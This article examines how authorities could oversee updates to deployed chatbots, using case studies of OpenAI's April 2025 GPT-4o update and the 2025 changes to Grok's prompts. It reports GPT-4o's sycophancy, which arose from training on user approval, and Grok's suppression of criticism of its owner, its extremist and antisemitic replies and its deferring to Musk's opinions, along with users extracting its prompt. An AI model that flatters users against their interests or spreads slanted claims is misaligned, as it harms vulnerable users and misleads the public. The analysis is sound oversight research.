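# Government oversight of updates to deployed language models

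## What changes in a language model after release, and what a regulator would need to see

Government oversight of updates to deployed language models is the effort by public authorities to track the changes AI companies make to their models after release and to check that the models still meet an agreed standard of conduct. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. With further training, it can hold a conversation and carry out tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. An update is any change to a released model, or to the system around it, that can alter its answers.

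In 2024 the leading developers released a handful of new models and made hundreds of updates to them, according to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by The Future Society, a civil society organisation, on the OECD's AI blog. Most of those updates received no oversight. The Future Society imagines a health start-up that builds a mental-health assistant on another company's model. After a routine update to that model, the assistant begins to echo patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance, even though the start-up has changed nothing. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter its users and OpenAI had to withdraw the update.

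### The layers of a chatbot

What a user takes for one model is a stack of parts, and the company can change each part separately.

The most basic part of a language model that can change is its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model itself. A very large initial training run gives the model most of its knowledge, and further training, called post-training, shapes its manner and values. A company can repeat post-training after release and serve the new weights under the old name. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company trained GPT-5 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, to recognise signs of emotional distress more accurately and to calm such conversations.

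Besides the weights, a company can change the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before the user writes anything, by editing the text. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its own apps in *System prompts*, but for current models the page shows a single version, which applies only to some chats with web search turned off.

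Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen questions and answers and can block them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's cloud service runs a content filter over OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) does not. The same model therefore behaves differently on the two services. A company that switched on a filter overnight would cause the same kind of difference from one day to the next, with no change to the model itself.

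Retrieval systems fetch web pages, files or notes from earlier chats and add them to the model's input. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant now gave richer answers when searching the web. The company did not say whether it had changed the search system, the model's weights or both, and readers of the announcement have no way to find out.

A router selects which model answers. In 2025 OpenAI began sending parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. From October it sent those parts to the retrained GPT-5 Instant instead. A person who had picked one model could therefore get an answer from another, though OpenAI said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Companies also set how long a reasoning model works. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time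 settings and accidentally shortened a third, Extended, which it restored on 4 February.

Last comes the app. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, from two of its models in ChatGPT.

Small changes in the upper layers can add up to something that looks like a worse model. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every turn, so the model lost the record of why it was taking its actions. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Several weeks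 of internal tests had found no harm from that line, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

None of the three changed the weights or affected the API. Outside testers commonly work through the API, so a regulator doing the same would presumably have missed the faults that users of the product encountered. These faults affected the quality of computer code rather than the model's values, but one line in a system prompt can just as easily change how a model talks to a teenager or a voter.

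### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that can point to different snapshots over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A hospital whose software used deepseek-chat from the start would have run on several different models without any change to its code.

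DeepSeek listed those releases publicly, so they were not silent. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent only if it affects users and no public disclosure ties it to a specific named version and date. OpenAI's note of 16 March 2026 on GPT-5.3 Instant is a borderline case because it gives a date, a product name and a description (fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers), but no snapshot identifier.

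Asking for a particular snapshot solves only part of the problem, because the company can still change the filters and instructions around it. Even an honest safety report may describe a system that is no longer in use. An outsider would want a chain of custody, a link anyone can check between the version evaluators tested and the version the company now serves. Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain at any of the nine companies they examined.

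### Which values, and who chooses them

The phrase "shared values" is vague, so to check a model against them, it has to mean testable standards of conduct with a public basis. Several sets of standards fit this definition, and different people choose different ones.

Legislatures choose the minimum standards in law. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) mentions the risk that a model recruiters use to screen job applications will mark people down for their names. Discrimination law may already supply the standard for that case, but the law sets no standard for most of what a chatbot does, such as flattering its users.

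Companies decide what goes into their behaviour documents, the published statements of how their models should act. Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution* (2026) in January and describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for the model. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) the company explains that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Outsiders can comment on the Model Spec but do not vote on changes.

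Public consultation gives outsiders a larger role. OpenAI has gathered public views through a process it calls collective alignment and used some of them in its September 2025 revision. The company still decided which suggestions to adopt, so the public's role was advisory. Governments can also specify values themselves and test or buy models on that basis, as China and the US federal government have done in very different ways.

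These standards can conflict, which is one reason to check a model against a specific written one. OpenAI adds that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing definite to argue about, and every hard case would be left to the model. A written rule also lets outsiders distinguish a fault from a deliberate choice. For example, when a chatbot declines to take sides on abortion, users cannot know whether this is a fault unless the company has stated what it intended.

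Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* how they and their colleagues at OpenAI turned such a text into a test. They selected 225 clauses of the Model Spec and, with the help of AI models, wrote 596 short conversations that challenge a model to follow them. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Each conversation comes with a note on what compliance would mean, which in this case is one haiku and nothing else. Another OpenAI model then grades the answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 is a pass.

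GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The gap between the last two is about a dozen conversations, too few to show that the newer model was worse. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since the conversations are simple, everyday ones and are not weighted by importance. A regulator would also worry that OpenAI wrote the standard, the questions and the grader. But a public body could apply the same method to a statute or the results of a consultation, provided the text had clauses definite enough to test.

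### When the standard moves too

The written standard for a model's behaviour changes as well as the model. OpenAI's release notes list four revisions of its Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed on 29 October 2026. The fifth, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also added guidance on how a model should use context such as memories of past conversations, and dropped most of the detailed style rules, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

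In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. He found no change to the red-line principles, OpenAI's highest-level commitments on human safety and human rights. Two differences matter for anyone testing a model against the document. OpenAI removed the sections on loving humanity and being curious along with the style rules, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI also moved the rule that a model should control and disclose the side effects of its actions from "root" level, where neither users nor developers can override it, to "user" level, where a user can override it with an explicit instruction.

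If a user tells an AI agent not to bother reporting the files it deletes, and the agent obeys, then on a plain reading it broke a root-level rule before 29 October but may comply with the Spec after that date. Mowshowitz adds that, according to the AI model he consulted, nothing changed functionally given what users could already do, so the practical effect may be slight. Even so, a pass or a fail means little without the date of the standard, because looser rules can raise a model's score.

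OpenAI also says it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its models do not yet fully reflect it. If a model's behaviour does not match the Spec just after a revision, an update may have introduced a fault, or training may not have caught up. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec and a changelog, which made Mowshowitz's comparison possible, but nobody outside the company can compare two versions of ChatGPT in that way.

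OpenAI states that the Spec covers the model but not monitoring, memory and other product features. A change to those features could alter how ChatGPT treats people without any change to the Spec.

### Four conditions for oversight

A regulator who wants to know whether an updated model still follows shared values needs notice of the change, access to examine it, a standard to judge it by, and the staff and legal power to act in time. Ezell and Loeb (2023), in *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, describe this as an ability to monitor, investigate and respond. The standard needs separate mention because it can change during an investigation that is otherwise going well, as the October revision shows.

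If a company doesn't report a change, the regulator learns of it from complaints or the press, if at all. A duty to report helps only with changes the company knows about. OpenAI unintentionally shortened its Extended setting, so it could hardly have announced the change beforehand.

A regulator can know that a model has changed and still lack the access it needs to investigate. Staff using only the public chat window could see that answers had become colder, but not whether the cause was new weights, a new prompt or a new filter. They might also be unable to repeat an earlier test on the old model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued with newer models. Contracts can also restrict testing. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it.

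Without a standard for how a model should behave, disputes about an update come down to taste. Suppose an update makes a chatbot warmer, which delights some users and alarms some parents. The regulator can measure the change in warmth precisely but has no basis for calling it a breach.

A regulator would also need to work quickly, because developers can change a model within days or weeks. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. It announced changes to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and again on 16 March. If a public laboratory took two months to test a version, most users would no longer have that version when the results came out. Even a quick finding would achieve little if the authority had no power to order a correction.

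### Who sees what today

Company staff see the most because they can inspect every layer and compare versions, but they may not always know what they have shipped. In the Claude Code episode, neither internal use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the faults at first. Staff also see less of what happens in other firms' products. Stein and colleagues describe a supply chain in which one company develops a model, another may host it and a third builds the application, as the language-learning company Duolingo did with GPT-4. The application's maker receives the usage data, which customers often expect to stay private.

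Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with continuing access inside an AI company. What they can examine and publish depends on their agreement with the company.

Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments had limited information about how people use AI systems and what effects the systems have. The British and American AI safety institutes had voluntary agreements to test models before release, and the researchers proposed extending these agreements to the period after release. Voluntary agreements are quick to set up, but they depend on companies' goodwill, and the companies with the least to hide may share the most. Mandatory reporting avoids that bias, but it requires legislation and officials who know what information to request.

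Outside researchers work from documentation, archived web pages and API responses. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure changes in weights, system prompts or routing, because companies with closed models do not expose them.

Users see only a model's answers, but they see far more of them than any tester does. Anthropic said that user feedback and specific, reproducible examples posted online allowed it to find and fix the Claude Code faults. For a regulator without inside access, a well-run complaints channel may give the earliest warning, though the first reports of a fault will be hard to distinguish from routine complaints. Anthropic had the same difficulty. It began investigating in early March and did not resolve the last of the faults until 20 April.

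## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. It withdrew the late April 2025 update less than a week after releasing it. Most of what outsiders know about the failure comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes in some detail how the company trains and tests an update.

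Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with its users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

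### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. For the next two days its staff watched usage data, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

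OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. That figure covers all ChatGPT users, not only those who used the updated model. Some of them would have used three different systems under one name within a week: the new model, the new model with an emergency prompt, and the old model again. An outsider who ran a test on Saturday and repeated it on Monday morning could have got different results without knowing why.

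### How the training produced flattery

OpenAI builds such an update by post-training a model in two stages. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec or pleases users. The choice of signals and their weights shape how the finished model behaves.

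The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

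OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while signals based on user approval score them 0.4 and 0.9. If one change moves 20% of the total weight to user approval, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. If a second change of the same size raises that share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to favour flattery. Someone who tested each change separately would have approved both, because either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead.

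OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check it. The company had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The Decoder's news summary *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* omits this caveat and reports that memory made the effect even stronger.

### Why the internal checks did not stop it

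OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The update generally did well on them, but they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

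OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, rather than excessive agreement with a sincere one. OpenAI did test answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) more to track progress than to stop a release. It reserved two further checks mainly for its most advanced models: tests for severe dangers such as help with bioweapons, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

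OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and measures how they respond. The users seemed to like it. But the measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. High approval is weak evidence of good answers when a model has been trained to win approval, so the test was badly suited to finding this fault.

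The only warning came from the experienced model designers who talk to every candidate model, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They were not explicitly checking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, but some also said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good scores and happy users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

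With hindsight, the testers' vague unease was clearly reason enough to delay the update. But similar unease presumably accompanies many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. The testers had no measurement to back up their impression. Even a crude one might have helped, such as having two users argue opposite sides of a question and counting how often the model agrees with both.

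### What an authority could have known

A regulator would have had no advance public notice of the change. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it, and later admitted that its release notes contained too little detail about what had changed. An official following users' complaints over the weekend could have learned that ChatGPT had become more flattering, but not what had caused the change.

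In its first statement, published after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that statement "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's longer account of 2 May. His blog post of the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), compares it to a good postmortem of a service outage. The public therefore learned about the new reward signal and the overruled testers a week after the rollout finished, when the faulty model was no longer in ChatGPT.

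Earlier notice alone would probably not have changed the outcome. An official who received OpenAI's test results on 23 April would have seen good scores, positive feedback from users and unease from a few experts. To object, the official would have needed a separate test for sycophancy or the power to demand one. A duty to report significant changes might not have helped either, if the company decided what was significant.

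OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and the company agreed with its critics that the update fell short of that standard. It began the rollback three days after completing the rollout, which is faster than a public authority is likely to act. But the decision was entirely OpenAI's. If the flattery had been milder, more users might have enjoyed it than complained, and OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to leave the update in place.

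### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to spot checks, improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised users a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring democratic ways to gather feedback on ChatGPT's default behavior.

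Outsiders can see follow-up on some of this. Guo and Wolfe's test measures how well models follow the Model Spec, and OpenAI has consulted the public through collective alignment. It now lists even small changes in tone, with dates, in its release notes, though the notes don't show whether it left out others.

The promise to block launches matters most and is the hardest to check. Any evidence that OpenAI has since held back an update because of its personality, or overruled its testers again, would be in internal records. The o4-mini rollback of June 2025 does not show whether OpenAI has kept the promise, because it came after release.

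### Action by state attorneys general

A company's public statements about safety can have legal consequences even when no law required the company to make them. US states can use consumer protection law against businesses that mislead customers, and state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have invoked those laws over chatbots.

Attorneys general began by writing to AI companies. In August 2025, a coalition of 44 warned them about chatbots that had sexually inappropriate conversations with children, according to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). That December, 42 attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, with sycophancy as a central complaint. They asked for a commitment to changes by 16 January 2026, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads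 Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, they alleged that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs had harmed children, the elderly and people with mental illness, as well as people with no earlier vulnerabilities.

According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the demands of the attorneys general included safety tests, independent audits, named executives with responsibility for the problem, a permanent warning on the screen where people type, and documented recall procedures with a record of success. OpenAI's 24-hour rollback could be an example of a recall, although no one outside the company supervised it.

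The letters were requests, but in 2026 states turned to lawsuits and a subpoena. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. On 12 June New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI told the press that it would respond "constructively" and already had measures in place to protect its customers (Fortune, 2026). A subpoena could in principle compel OpenAI to hand over the test results and records of the launch decisions that it chose to summarise in May 2025.

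Without such records, a state has to build its case from sources outside the company. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". Much of its evidence comes from press reports, academic studies and private lawsuits. Florida describes the updates to ChatGPT by listing named models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, whereas OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o alone.

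Florida alleges that ChatGPT's sycophancy is a design feature, while OpenAI described the sycophancy of the April 2025 update as unintended. OpenAI's account contains evidence for both claims. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and the company withdrew the update within days, which is consistent with a mistake. But OpenAI had also trained the model on user approval and launched it despite its testers' doubts because users liked it, which a state could present as a decision to put popularity first. Training records and notes from the launch decision would help a court decide between these interpretations.

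On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Five of them had signed the December letter. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in the newsletter Platformer. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa also accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

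These are still only allegations, and they concern ChatGPT in general. Neither Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nor Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, mentions the April 2025 update. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It told Levy that the version for teenagers has safeguards against content on self-harm, violence and eating disorders.

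West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, says instead that ChatGPT has no age verification and no guardrails for conversations about suicide. Part of this disagreement may be about timing, since OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a separate set of features, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. To judge what happened to a particular teenager, a court would need to know which model and which protections were in place on the day, and it would have to rely largely on OpenAI's records to find out.

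Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, argued that state attorneys general can move quickly while Congress deliberates. They did act before Congress, but their October suits came almost eighteen months after the GPT-4o update. A group of 42 attorneys general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2023, and the company did not agree to stronger child-safety measures and an $18 billion settlement until August 2026. On a similar timetable, the suits against OpenAI could change how it builds future models, but any orders would come long after it had replaced the versions the states complained about.

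## Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, changed how it handled political subjects three times in 2025. Its instructions had changed each time, and by xAI's account the model had not been retrained. OpenAI, by contrast, had retrained GPT-4o before it began to flatter people. Anyone on X can ask Grok a question in a post and get a public reply, so users could easily compare the replies they saw.

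### February: sources to ignore

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users asked Grok 3, xAI's model at the time, who spread the most misinformation. With its "Think" setting on, Grok displays its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour once. According to VentureBeat, a user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the line responsible: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line came from the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

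By Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. xAI did not say exactly how long the instruction had been active. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he told users that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved. If all of this is right, one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner and the US president without a colleague's approval.

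### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, according to the xAI statement reproduced by Neowin. For several hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that users were again the first to notice.

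Two days later xAI called the change an "unauthorised modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. It did not publish the wording or name the person responsible. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised stricter review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts.

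Soon afterwards, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was the cause, and outsiders had no way to find out.

### July: old instructions return

The July incident involved two changes, only one of which was public. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited Grok's published prompt. The new text included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*) and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

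At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that runs before the Grok bot receives a post. According to xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally gave the bot old instructions that the company had meant to stop using. Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot's replies. xAI apologised and restored the account on 12 July.

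The deprecated instructions told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to "reflect the tone and context of the post", according to Dataconomy. On a public network where people bait the bot with extremist posts, following the second instruction means replying in the same extremist tone, though it might be harmless in a private chat with a polite user.

xAI blamed the accident and not the edit it had made on purpose a few days earlier. But both sets of instructions were in force on 8 July, and Czopek judged that Grok's instructions and training, and the material it draws on, had all likely played a role. Separating the two would require running the same model on the same posts with each set of instructions alone, which only xAI could do.

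### Why a few lines are enough

A language model generates each word of an answer from all the text it is given. For Grok on X, that text can include the system prompt, the thread it is replying to and search results, as well as the user's question. Developers train their models to give the system prompt special weight so that they can change a product's behavior without retraining the model. The company's servers attach the prompt to every request, so an edited line takes effect for everyone at the next reply.

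The February incident was close to an experiment on how an instruction affects a model's answers. Grok named Trump before the instruction was added, avoided naming him while it was in place, and named him again after it was removed. This happened over a weekend, which is too little time to retrain a large model twice. What Grok had learned about Trump and misinformation therefore stayed in its weights, and the instruction only kept it out of the answers.

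In July xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). On the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, according to Maginative. Prompts can bring out a tendency quickly but are much less dependable for removing one. xAI's and Musk's statements can both be true, since the update changed the instructions and not the weights, but a model with different training might have resisted those instructions or had less material to draw on when it followed them.

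Rules that apply to the trained model can miss changes to its instructions. Suppose a law requires safety tests whenever a developer trains a new model, or applies only above a certain amount of training computation. An inspector who compared Grok's weights on 7 and 8 July would have found them unchanged and had nothing to report under that law. A requirement to report prompt changes would work better, but not for unauthorised or accidental changes, which is how xAI describes these.

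### What the published prompts show

Babuschkin had said in February that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok, according to Latin Times. But users could see the prompts only by getting Grok to reveal them. After May, xAI posted them on GitHub, a code-sharing website that keeps a dated record of every edit. The company said the public could review each change and give feedback, according to IT-Online.

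By publishing Grok's prompts, xAI gives users more information than most chatbot users get, and this has been useful. Reporters could quote the "politically incorrect" line in July because xAI had published it. A week later xAI found that Grok 4, its next model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when a user asked what it thought. xAI adjusted the prompt and posted the edit, which Willison (2025) linked to on his blog, so anyone could read what it had added. However, the fault had not come from a line in the prompt, and a reader of the old version would have had little reason to expect it. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and had then searched for its maker's.

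The larger problem is that the file on GitHub is a copy, and nothing proves that it matches the text on xAI's servers. xAI could edit one without the other, deliberately or by mistake. It could also publish the prompt accurately and still add text to the model's input somewhere else, which is roughly what happened on 7 July. Someone who read the published prompt that night would presumably have seen the deliberate edit but missed the deprecated instructions.

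Outsiders can ask the chatbot to recite its prompt, as Walls did, but a model can invent a plausible text, and a company can tell it to refuse. Asking the same questions every day may show a change in the answers, but not its cause. To be certain, someone would have to compare the published file with the company's own records, which an outsider can do only with the company's permission or legal power.

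### Official responses in 2025

The February and May changes ended before an authority could plausibly have opened a case. In July, Turkey acted within days after Grok reportedly insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation and a court restricted access to the chatbot's content in the country, according to eWeek. The standard Turkey applied was respect for national leaders, which many other countries would not want to enforce. Turkey could act quickly because it had an existing offence to apply and a court willing to block content, and neither required anyone to learn why Grok had changed.

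On 19 September, about ten weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, the European Commission sent X a request for information about Grok that included questions on the posts, according to PPC Land. It made the request under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In December the Commission fined X €120 million under the same law for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and blocking researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern Grok, but the last breach is relevant to it because Grok's replies on X are public posts that researchers might want to collect. X has challenged the fine in court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the challenge.

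### The image-editing investigations of 2026

Authorities responded much faster to Grok's image editing. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people, some of them children, on request, including by undressing them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The cause was a product feature with weak safeguards, not a rewritten prompt, but the cases show which laws can apply to a chatbot's behaviour after release.

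The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January 2026. The DSA applies to the service and not to the model, so it doesn't matter whether a change is to the weights, the prompt or the app. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. They must also send the Commission a report before they deploy a function with a "critical impact" on those risks, and one question in the case is whether X did so for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

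This is formally a duty to give advance notice of a change, but the company first decides whether the change is critical, and X seems unlikely to file a report over one sentence in a prompt. X does not seem to have treated even Grok as a whole as a risk. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

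The Commission can order interim measures and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it. By then the EU had banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, and Vergnolle asks whether it needed a new rule or only stricter enforcement of the existing one.

**Online safety law.** Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January, ten days after Ofcom's first contact, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The change can't be attributed to Ofcom alone, because California and other authorities had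 also opened inquiries, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

The formal case has taken far longer. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. Such requests could be used to check a published prompt against a company's records. In February and March, Ofcom staff also examined Grok on X through accounts that Ofcom managed, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it keeps updated. X said it had already changed Grok by then, so the results could show whether the fix worked but not how Grok had behaved at New Year. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, describes findings that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, so the fix was at best incomplete.

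On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including complaints about it. It had not yet issued a provisional finding and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order changes and fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has to go to court to block a service or cut off its payments. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that this route does not allow "particularly speedy action". In his letter *Online Safety Act* (2026), Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order interim steps itself in urgent cases.

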